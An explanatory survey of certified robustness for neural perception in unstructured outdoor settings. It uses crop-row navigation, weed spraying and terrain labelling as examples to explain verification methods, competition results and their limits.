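# Certified robustness of neural perception in unstructured outdoor settings

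## What a robustness certificate says and why outdoor perception is hard

Farm robots and off-road vehicles use neural networks on camera images to steer between rows of plants, find weeds to spray, and identify ground they can cross. A small change in the image can produce a large change in the network's output. A robustness certificate guarantees, either by proof or with a stated statistical confidence, that the output stays within given limits for every image in a defined set of changed images. Researchers developed most certification methods on benchmark images, such as handwritten digits, and mostly for slight changes to pixel values. Images from fields, orchards, forests and quarries vary in other ways, because dust and haze reduce contrast, low sun shines into the lens, and leaves swing across the view.

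### Images, networks and three tasks

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour camera records three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image 320 pixels wide and 240 high is a vector of 230,400 numbers, which engineers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A vision network is a function f that maps such a vector to an output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph of simple operations that together map one vector of real numbers to another. Depending on the task, the output may be one label for the whole image, a label for each pixel, a set of boxes around objects, or a measured quantity such as an angle.

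Ideally, one would prove that f gives the right answer for every image. Albarghouthi considers this unrealistic, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, and people train networks precisely where such a definition is missing. Recognising a weed is just as hard to define. Robustness is easier to define, since it compares the network's output on one image with its output on similar images, which doesn't require a definition of a weed.

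The main example here is CropFollow (Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues, 2021, *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots*), a navigation system for a small four-wheeled robot that drives under the leaves of corn or soybean, between two rows about 0.75 m apart. Tractors and drones above the crop can use satellite positioning, but under the canopy the signal weakens and reflects off the plants, so the robot must estimate its position from a forward-facing camera. Two networks each take a 320 × 240 colour image. One returns the heading φ, the robot's angle to the row. The other returns the sideways position as a ratio, d = d_L / (d_L + d_R), where d_L and d_R are the distances to the left and right rows, so d = 0.5 in the middle of the lane. A filter combines both outputs with inertial sensor readings, and a controller computes the turn that brings the robot back to the centre.

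On validation images, the average error was 1.99 degrees in heading and 0.04 in the ratio d, or 3 cm in a 0.75 m lane. Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++*, ran the successor system on a planting robot 0.45 m wide, which leaves only 0.15 m on either side, so the robot touches the stalks if d drifts by 0.2 from the centre. Unlike its predecessor, CropFollow++ uses its network to locate three points in the image (the vanishing point of the rows and the two points where the rows reach the lower edge), then calculates heading and distance from them using geometry.

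Weed spraying is the second task. A camera points down at the crop, and a network draws a box around each weed or labels each pixel as crop, weed or soil. A nozzle then sprays herbicide on the weeds. A missed weed keeps growing, and a crop plant mistaken for a weed gets sprayed.

The third task, terrain labelling, gives every pixel a class that a driving system can use. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Min, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents 57,808 frames from woodland, farmland, gravel tracks and similar places in China, with classes such as safe road, boundary transition zone, puddle and rock. The colour images are 1280 × 720 pixels, so a network that labels each pixel returns 921,600 labels per frame.

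### The form of a certificate

Write x for an image and S(x) for the perturbation set, the exact collection of changed images that the certificate covers. Every robustness certificate then has the form

for every x′ in S(x), the output f(x′) satisfies P,

where P is some property of the output. For a classifier, P is usually that the label stays the same. For the crop-row robot, P might be that the heading moves by no more than 2 degrees and the ratio by no more than 0.05. For terrain labelling it might be that no pixel with the label "rock" turns into "safe road". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between verification programs, state every problem in this way, as a condition on the input together with a condition on the output.

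The most common choice for S(x) is a norm ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance ε of x. Two distances matter most:

- L-infinity: the largest change to any single value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, is at most ε.
- L2: the total Euclidean length of the change, √(Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), is at most ε.

These sets are small, even for the 320 × 240 image. An ordinary camera stores 256 levels per value, so one level is 1/255 of the range. An L-infinity ball of radius 2/255 allows all 230,400 values to change independently by up to two levels. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, or all of them to shift by about a quarter of a level. If a leaf covers one per cent of the picture and changes each value there by 0.3, the L-infinity distance is 0.3, or some 76 levels, and the L2 distance is 14.4. If a cloud moves off the sun and adds 0.1 to every value, the L2 distance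 is 48. Both images lie far outside either ball, although a person could still recognise the scene easily.

Enlarging the ball to cover harmless changes can also bring in images whose correct label is doubtful. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, compared two altered copies of a handwritten digit. On their pixel scale, the brightened copy lay at an L-infinity distance of 17.16 from the original, and a copy with random noise, whose correct label is doubtful, lay at 16.02. Any ball large enough to contain the brightened copy therefore contains the noisy one too, and the certificate would require the same label for both. Kouvaros and Lomuscio propose building S(x) from the transformation itself. For a change of light, each pixel value p becomes αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness, and S(x) contains the images produced as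 α and β vary over chosen ranges. A change described by a few physical parameters in this way is called a semantic perturbation. The resulting set can include images far from x while excluding the noisy copy.

Whatever the shape of S(x), the certificate covers only the images inside it and guarantees nothing about an image just outside. The guarantee is also local, because S(x) covers only the neighbourhood of one particular x. CropFollow's camera runs at 30 frames per second, so it produces 108,000 images in an hour, none of which was in any test set. A certificate for a test image applies to a new frame only if that frame falls inside S(x), which practically never happens when S(x) is a small norm ball. To cover the frames themselves, the robot would have to compute a new certificate for each one.

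A certificate can also cover an incorrect output. Kouvaros and Lomuscio require only that x′ get the same label as x, whether or not that label is correct. Sivakumar and colleagues show a frame from the CropFollow++ deployment in corn where the plants on one side are missing and the network mistook the neighbouring row for the robot's own left row. A verifier might well prove that the output barely changes over a small ball around that frame, and the certificate would be valid even though the robot was steering by the wrong row.

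Li, Xie and Li (2020) instead include the true label in the definition in *SoK*, their survey of the field. The usual score, certified accuracy, also depends on the true label. It is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified for a given perturbation set. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier certifies 700 of those 900 along with 40 of the misclassified images, certified accuracy is 70 per cent. For a measured quantity such as heading, the error at x and the certified limit on change can be added to bound the error over S(x). If the predicted heading for x is 3 degrees off and a certificate limits its change to 2 degrees over S(x), the error anywhere in S(x) is at most 5 degrees, provided that the perturbations don't change the true heading (turning the camera would). The 3-degree error can only be measured on a labelled image,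 and a robot on the move has no labels.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to produce such a proof. It is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if a counterexample exists in S(x) whenever it fails to verify an image. For a classifier, the problem is to minimise the margin over S(x), where the margin is the network's score for the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the minimum is above zero, the label cannot change within S(x).

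A verifier that finds that minimum exactly is complete, but Li and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so the known exact methods can need time that grows exponentially with network size. Most verifiers for larger networks therefore compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is proven robust at that image. If it is negative, the verifier returns "not verified", and the user cannot tell whether the network is fragile at that image or the bound is too loose. Some methods use random sampling and give a weaker form of soundness. For an image that is not robust, they return "not verified" with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent.

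Verification algorithms are proved sound for exact real numbers, but the programs that implement them round. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks that they could prove robust by analysis and ran five leading verifiers on them. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug. The field seems to take such errors seriously, since the VNN-COMP rules award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for an incorrect one.

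### Three things called a guarantee

People in this field use "guarantee" for at least three things, which are easy to confuse. A robustness certificate gives a worst-case bound on how far the output can change over a set of images around one image. For example, it might establish that the detector will still draw a box around a particular weed if each pixel value changes by up to two levels. It does not measure how often weeds of that kind appear or how often the detector misses them.

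A bound on the average error rate covers many images together, so it permits failure on any single image. An example might be that a sprayer misses at most one weed in ten over images from a given source. Weeding experiments with labelled field images aim at bounds of this sort, which hold only if later images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) simulated a road vehicle and a corn-row robot and measured how often the network's output fell within a range they had proved safe for the controller. They warn against reading this share as the probability that the system is safe unless the sampled conditions match those the machine will meet. They sampled conditions uniformly, but conditions over a growing season are not uniformly distributed.

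Official approval is a decision by an authority or an assessor that a machine may be sold or used. It covers the whole machine, including its brakes and emergency stop. Ladner and colleagues use "certification" in this official sense when they write that formal guarantees are essential for certification in safety-critical applications. In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues described regulators in several industries, including agriculture, as still drawing up their definitions and processes. A robustness certificate can be part of the evidence for approval, but neither it nor an error-rate bound amounts to approval.

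### What makes a scene unstructured

An unstructured outdoor setting is a place without lane markings, regular surfaces or controlled lighting. Min and colleagues contrast such settings with roads, where markings, signs and good maps make the surroundings roughly predictable for a driving system. Off the road, they write, objects have irregular shapes and blurred boundaries, and the class of a patch of ground can be unclear. This ambiguity affects certificates directly, because certified accuracy assumes that every pixel has a correct label.

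A corn field is also an unstructured setting, even though a machine planted it in straight rows. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso et al., 2026) lists irregular planting, erosion and stretches of missing plants as normal features of fields, and attributes about half of the autonomy failures in earlier work to such features. Gaps also led to interventions in the CropFollow++ deployment, as did weeds that hid the rows or blocked the way, bumps that threw the robot's heading to one side, and plants in the middle of the lane. Free space is also an unreliable guide to where a robot can drive, because the robot can safely push through a hanging leaf but not through a stalk.

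Plants also change appearance as they grow. *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* reports that networks trained on only one growth stage, early or late, performed poorly on the other. In *AdaCropFollow*, Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues trained CropFollow on 6,733 images of early-season corn and tested it on three late-season corn scenes and an orchard. The average heading error was 0.05 to 0.11 radians (about 3 to 6 degrees) in the corn and 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) in the orchard. In the corn, the ratio was off by 0.13 to 0.15, or 10 to 11 cm in a 0.75 m lane, which is most of the planting robot's clearance. The later images came from a different camera, so growth and light may not account for the whole increase in error.

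Light changes with the hour and the weather, and under a canopy it breaks up into patches of sun and deep shade. Rain, fog and snow account for 59 per cent of the frames collected by Min and colleagues, and darkness accounts for 23 per cent. They sought out bad weather, so these shares do not estimate how often a vehicle would meet it. Dust and mud settle on the lens and appear in every frame until somebody wipes it. Leaves close to the camera can hide the rows completely. *CA-Cut* (2025), a paper on training networks for the same kind of robot, says that sorting pixels by colour often fails under the canopy because of occlusion and clutter.

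Engineers deal with this variety partly by limiting it. They state an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a machine is meant to work. For the crop-row robot, it could specify corn in 0.75 m rows, certain growth stages, daylight, a clean lens and no gaps longer than a certain length. These conditions describe the world, but S(x) is a set of images, so connecting the two requires a description of how the world changes the image. Hsieh and colleagues model the camera as a function of the vehicle's state and of environmental parameters such as lighting and the nature of the surface. They do not try to prove anything about that function because, on a real machine, engineers may not know all the parameters, the parameters may change over time, and their exact effect on the image is unknown.

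The formula αp + β adequately describes an even change of brightness. A gap in the row has no comparable description, because the image with the gap shows soil and distant plants that the image without it does not contain. The property P is also hard to define for a gap. Tommaselli and colleagues observe that where the row disappears, the geometry that should yield a position is ill-posed, so it is hard to say what output a certificate should protect.

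## Proofs that cover every small change to the pixels

Verifiers can compute a lower bound on the margin in several ways. Interval bounds take the least computing time but are the loosest. Linear relaxation takes longer and is usually tighter, and branch and bound can find the exact minimum margin if it has enough time.

A function with a single input shows how they differ. Let x be a shift in brightness between −0.2 and 0.2, and let the margin be

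y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.06,

where a positive y means that the label is correct. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common non-linear operation in vision networks. It returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For x below 0, both ReLU terms are 0 and y is 0.06. As x goes from 0 to 0.1, y rises to 0.16, and it stays there. The minimum is therefore 0.06, and the property is true. Nobody can plot the margin of a real network in this way, because it has too many inputs and units, so a verifier must find a bound instead.

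### Interval bounds

An interval method computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, one operation at a time. In the example, x lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 0.2]. The value x − 0.1 lies in [−0.3, 0.1], so ReLU(x − 0.1) lies in [0, 0.1]. The smallest y that these limits allow is 0 − 0.1 + 0.06 = −0.04, so the method cannot prove that y stays positive.

The figure of −0.04 combines two situations that cannot occur together. ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is at or below 0, and ReLU(x − 0.1) reaches 0.1 only when x is 0.2. Interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x.

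In a real network, each layer computes weighted sums z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. To get the lower limit of z, the method uses the lower limit of xᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. It does the reverse for the upper limit. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the method again ignores how the inputs to each layer depend on each other, so the limits widen with depth. For a deep network trained in the usual way, they soon become too wide to prove anything.

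### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves part of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU is known to lie in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the unit simply returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Either way it is already linear and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and the two lines are

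αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the lower slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

Both units in the example are unstable. The first enters y with a plus sign, so a lower bound on y needs its lower line, αx. The second enters with a minus sign, so the bound needs its upper line, 0.1 × (x − 0.1 + 0.3)/0.4, which simplifies to 0.25x + 0.05. Therefore

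y ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.05) + 0.06 = (α − 0.25)x + 0.01.

With a slope of α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and y is at least 0.01 for every x, which proves the property. With α = 0, the lower bound is −0.04, no better than intervals, and with α = 1 it is −0.14.

CROWN, the method after which a whole family of verifiers is named, applies this substitution to deep networks. It starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unstable unit by one of its two lines, until the margin is bounded below by a linear function c·x′ + c₀ of the pixel values. Over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around the image x, the minimum of that function is

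c·x + c₀ − ε Σ|cᵢ|.

The last term shows why large images are difficult. A 320 × 240 colour image has 230,400 values, so at a radius of 2/255, coefficients with an average size of only 0.001 subtract 1.8 from the bound.

The original CROWN sets each slope to either 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, and both choices fail in the example. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, which would find 0.25. This takes considerably more computation than intervals. The two lines for a unit depend on its limits l and u, and tight limits require a separate backward calculation for each unstable unit in every layer, repeated as the slopes change.

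### Branch and bound

If the relaxed bound is still negative, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. Splitting the example at x = 0 fixes the state of the first ReLU. For x between −0.2 and 0, both units return 0 and y is exactly 0.06. For x between 0 and 0.2, the first unit returns x. The second unit's input lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so its upper line is 0.5x, and y ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.06, which is smallest at x = 0. The bound over both cases is 0.06, the true minimum. Interval bounds can also reach 0.06, but they need a second split at x = 0.1.

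On a network, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample by following the gradient from several starting images. If one turns up, the property is false.
2. Compute a lower bound for the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable unit and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at most 0 and one in which it is at least 0. The unit is exactly linear in each.
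4. Bound both subproblems, discard any with a positive bound, and split the rest again until none remain or time runs out.

Splitting the range of each input, as in the example, works for networks with a handful of inputs. Image networks have thousands, so verifiers split on the units instead, treating "at most 0" and "at least 0" as separate cases. Each split can double the number of subproblems, so 50 unstable units could in principle produce about 10¹⁵. If the bounds are tight, verifiers settle most subproblems early. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for including each case's condition in the bound calculation itself. The program also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of unit states.

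Exact encodings leave the case analysis to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, each unstable unit gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and its output v must satisfy v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ ua and v ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 0 forces v = 0, and a = 1 forces v = z, so the constraints represent the ReLU exactly. SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, treat the two states of a unit as a logical choice. When a combination of states proves impossible, an SMT solver can record the reason and avoid the same conflict elsewhere. Both methods are complete but slow down sharply as the number of unstable units grows. α,β-CROWN uses the mixed-integer form only for smaller networks.

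### What the leading verifiers can prove

The annual VNN-COMP contest is the best public comparison of these programs, which run on cloud computers of equal cost. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with nine more benchmarks in an extended track. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum for the regular track was 1,600. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9. NeuralSAT, which uses conflict learning from SMT solvers, scored 1,430.2, and PyRAT, which propagates sets of another shape, called zonotopes, scored 1,228.4.

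The total scores hide large differences between image tasks. For α,β-CROWN, the 2025 results on six of them were:

| Benchmark | Input values | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
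| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The table does not give certified accuracy. The organisers of the first three benchmarks kept the contest hard by removing images that basic CROWN-style bounds could already certify, so the share of provable images in an ordinary test set would be higher. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 values change, so the result is less remarkable than the network's size suggests. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are tiny, yet 75 of their problems were left unresolved, partly because transformers contain operations that are harder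 to enclose between straight lines.

Traffic signs are the closest of these to a field camera's task, since the photographs come from roads and vary in shade, viewpoint and faded colour. The benchmark tests three images for each of three networks at five radii, from 1 to 15 on the networks' pixel scale, which gives 45 problems. Only two problems stayed undecided, so at least seven of the nine at the smallest radius have counterexamples. The networks use weights or activations of only +1 and −1 to save memory and energy, which would also suit a small farm robot.

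The 2026 contest had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points. Ladner and colleagues report that it decided 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 problems, up from 64.5 per cent a year earlier, and 88.5 per cent of the TinyImageNet problems, up from 87.5 per cent. Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points and no wrong verdicts. Its developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

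SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN, but never branches by splitting a problem into smaller ones. Across the regular track it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of networks that classify malware, it proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121, so branching added almost nothing there. On CIFAR-100 it proved none, partly because easy images had been removed.

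Both contests also produced some unreliable verdicts. In 2025 the organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth. Without the tolerance, the tool NNV received credit for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, more than any other tool, but 19 of those verdicts counted as wrong when the tolerance was applied. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its totals may include results that are not proofs. In 2026 NeuralSAT had 94 verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one.

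None of the benchmarks in the two reports uses images from a farm or from off-road driving. CropFollow takes 230,400 input values, which is between the numbers for VGG-16 and the Collins Aerospace network. Its output suits these verifiers well, because the condition that the heading moves by at most 2 degrees is just two linear bounds on one number. Time would be a problem, because the limit for each CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image was 100 seconds, and a camera at 30 frames per second records 3,000 images in that time.

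### Training for certification

Developers can make a network easier to certify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the error on the training images. Certified training also computes a bound on the worst error within a ball around each image and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Interval bounds require little enough computation to calculate at every training step, and they are much tighter on a network trained with them. MTL-IBP combines this interval penalty with the error on adversarially altered images, so that training doesn't rely on the loose bound alone.

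For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images and L-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
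| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training networks for these proofs sharply reduces their accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas those trained for a radius of eight grey levels classify about 57 per cent correctly. Such a loss would be hard to justify in a weed sprayer, because the proofs cover changes of only eight levels and a passing cloud can shift every pixel by 25.

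The verifier also limits the result for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but that figure counts timeouts as failures. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6. The 2,994 timeouts alone used nearly 35 days of computing time.

### Labels for every pixel

A terrain-labelling network classifies each pixel separately, so in principle a verifier could bound one margin per pixel. But running branch and bound on all 921,600 margins in an off-road frame is infeasible. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the search by designing the network so that a given change to the input can change its outputs only by a limited amount.

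A function f is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Computing the smallest valid L for a trained network is NP-hard. Massena and colleagues instead constrain every layer during training so that it cannot stretch distances. Multiplying the layers' constants then gives a usable L for the whole network. Their design follows DeepLabV3, a widely used convolutional network for labelling pixels. They exclude standard attention layers, the core of transformers, because those layers have no such constant.

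If the network has Lipschitz constant L, one ordinary run is enough to compute the certificate. When the top class at a pixel leads the second by m, the smallest score change that can alter the label lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the second by m/2, a change of length m/√2. An input change shorter than m/(√2 L) therefore cannot change that pixel's label.

The guarantee for a whole image is better than these separate radii suggest, because one limit applies to all the pixels together. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20, and the L2 distance is limited to 0.1. Each of the first three could change on its own. Changing the first two together uses 0.05² + 0.06² = 0.0061 of the allowed 0.1² = 0.01, but adding the third would bring the total to 0.0125, so at most two of the four can change at once. The method sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up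 the squared radii until the next one would exceed the squared limit. Pixels that are already wrong count as errors from the start and add nothing to the sum. The result is pessimistic, since it assumes that image changes could produce any output change of the permitted length.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80 per cent at an L2 radius of 0.1 and 77.34 per cent at 0.17. The calculation took about 0.1 seconds per 1024 × 1024 pixel image on a data-centre graphics processor. A competing certificate based on random sampling reached 83.13 and 84.84 per cent at the same radii, but it took more than 60 seconds per image and has a small probability of error.

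This speed might make it possible to certify each new frame. Measuring accuracy requires true labels, which a moving robot does not have, but the same sorting procedure can also give a lower bound on the share of pixels that would keep their predicted label. A vehicle could compute this bound while driving, perhaps for the region directly ahead, and slow down if it fell too low. This would help detect unstable predictions, but not predictions that are stable and wrong.

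The small radius is a greater obstacle than the speed. A 1024 × 1024 colour image has about 3.1 million values, and an L2 distance of 0.1 lets all of them shift by only a seventieth of a grey level. Rounding the values to 256 levels, as an ordinary camera does, moves the image by about 2.0, twenty times the radius. Sensor noise alone would normally make two successive frames of a motionless field differ by more than 0.1.

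Massena and colleagues also tested a medical task, finding polyps in images from inside the bowel, where the important error is a missed polyp. The certificate guarantees that the network misses at most 61.2 per cent of polyp pixels at a radius of 0.1, and at most 87.1 per cent at 0.3. For a sprayer, a similar bound of 61 per cent on missed weed pixels would be of little use. The true worst case may be milder than these bounds. When the team attacked 500 pet photographs with several methods, accuracy stayed above the certified value, and the gap widened as the radius grew.

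### Boxes and keypoints

The property to prove is harder to state for a detector, because the network proposes many boxes and later steps discard most of them. The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP, named after a popular family of detectors, simplifies the problem by replacing the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one and reducing the image to 52 × 52 pixels, about a twenty-eighth as many as in CropFollow's input. The network still proposes five boxes in each of 13 × 13 grid cells, 845 in all.

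The property requires only that at least one of these boxes still predicts the same object with a confidence above a threshold. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved it for 61 of 72 problems, NeuralSAT for 52 and PyRAT for 40. NNV received credit for 71, with the same reservation about its probabilistic method. For a weed sprayer, such a proof would leave out much of what matters, because new boxes could appear on crop plants without violating the property. The property also applies to the network's raw output, before the detector merges overlapping boxes.

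A stronger property would bound the position of the box. If bound propagation shows that each edge of a 20 × 20 pixel box around a weed moves by at most 2 pixels, the worst case is a box that shrinks to 16 × 16. Its overlap with the original (the shared area divided by the combined area) is 256/400, or 0.64. A designer could check whether a nozzle aimed at the smaller box would still hit the plant.

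Keypoints allow a more direct link to steering. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider a network that finds 23 points on a parked aeroplane in an overhead image. A geometric calculation then recovers the aeroplane's pose (its position and orientation) from these points. The researchers work backwards from the permitted error in the pose to find how far each keypoint may move. The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, with a score at every pixel, so they treat each pixel as a class. The limit on a keypoint's movement then becomes a condition on which classes may score highest, which an ordinary verifier can check. They also replace softmax, a non-linear operation that is hard to bound, with averaging over neighbouring pixels. Their perturbation sets are blends of an original image with altered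 versions of it, which allows physical changes such as different lighting.

The same reasoning would apply to the three keypoints of CropFollow++. Suppose the crop rows reach the lower edge of a 320-pixel-wide image at columns 40 and 280, with the robot's centre line at column 160. The left and right distances are then both 120 pixels, and the ratio d is 0.5. The ratio changes most when both points move in the same direction, and a shift of k pixels then changes it by k/240. To keep d within 0.05, the certificate must therefore show that neither point moves by more than 12 pixels. The vanishing point would need a separate limit derived from the permitted heading error.

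### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A proof applies to one network with one set of weights, but papers on certified robustness tend to present a single number as evidence for a training method or a design. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) tested how much such numbers depend on chance. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, among other things. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image.

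The networks had an average accuracy of 99.468 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The average falls steeply, from 81.6 per cent at radius 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, so a slight difference in robustness between two networks becomes a large difference in the share certified at 0.007. This explains part of the spread at that radius.

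Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. These photographs are the closest to natural terrain of all the images here, although Le and Cao reduced them to 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. Accuracy was about 84 per cent. The networks were far more fragile than those for digits, with the average certified share already down to 55.8 per cent at a radius of 0.0007. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

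Choosing the seed with the best result does not reliably solve the problem. When Le and Cao divided the 100 images into two halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on each half was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.311 for the Mars images. Chance may explain some of the low correlation, since there were ten networks and 50 images in each half, but a developer who picked the best network on one half would often have been disappointed by its score on the other.

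The same paper lists eleven studies that report improvements in certified robustness of between 2 and 10 percentage points, none with a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that many of these gains are unconvincing because results vary more than that between seeds. Their conclusion is somewhat too strong, since their own networks had ordinary training, whereas many of the methods in those studies train specifically for certification, which may reduce the variation. Still, a difference of a few points between two single networks is weak evidence that one method is better, including in the certified-training table above, where each row describes one network.

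A farm machine manufacturer may retrain a crop-row network during the season as the plants grow. The new network can match the old one in accuracy but have a very different certified accuracy, so the manufacturer would have to run the verifier again after every update.

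## Proofs for haze, lighting, blur and camera motion

A passing cloud changes every pixel of a CropFollow image, but it does not change them independently. It changes the light, and one or two numbers describe most of the effect. Proofs for semantic perturbations use those numbers as the input:

1. Write every pixel of the changed image as a function of a few physical parameters, such as haze density or camera angle.
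2. Bound each pixel over the chosen range of parameters, with limits that depend on the same parameters.
3. Pass these limits to a verifier, which carries them through the network by bound propagation and splits the parameter range wherever the result is too loose.

### Changes that fit into one extra layer

For brightness, contrast, uniform haze and some kinds of blur, the pixels are already linear in the parameter, so nobody needs to bound them separately. For a given image x, each of these changes has the form

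x′ = r + z·s,

where z is the parameter, and r and s are two constant images of the same size as x. For brightness, r is x itself and s has the value 1 everywhere. For contrast around a grey value μ, r is μ everywhere and s is x − μ. An engineer can therefore put a layer in front of the network that takes the single number z and returns x′. This layer only multiplies and adds, like the layers that verifiers already handle, so an ordinary verifier can check the combined network.

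The extra layer also preserves the way pixels change together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.3 and 0.4, and the brightness of the whole image may rise or fall by 0.1. Both pixels shift by the same amount, so the second is always 0.1 brighter than the first. A verifier given only their separate ranges, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5, would have to allow for any difference between −0.1 and 0.3, including cases where the first pixel is brighter and the edge is reversed.

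Splitting becomes cheap too, because cutting the range of z into 100 pieces creates only 100 subproblems.

### Uniform haze and real haze

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, examined small image classifiers under haze, contrast and blur. They model haze as a blend of the image with a single colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

For haze, the image is clear at ε = 0 and a solid block of colour at ε = 1. They model contrast as (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), clipped to between 0 and 1, and blur with a bell-shaped kernel whose width grows with ε. Neither is linear in ε, and they gave formal proofs for haze only. A change of variable would have helped for contrast, because the formula equals 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/(1 − ε), which is linear in 1/(1 − ε) apart from the clipping, and ReLUs can represent the clipping.

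The results for contrast and blur come from testing, which was also used for haze as a comparison. A binary search starts with values of ε from 0 to 1, tries the middle value, keeps the half in which the label seems to change, and stops when the range is narrower than 0.002. The search is fast, but it checks only about ten values of ε. The formal version uses the verifier Marabou to check whether any value up to a given ε changes the label.

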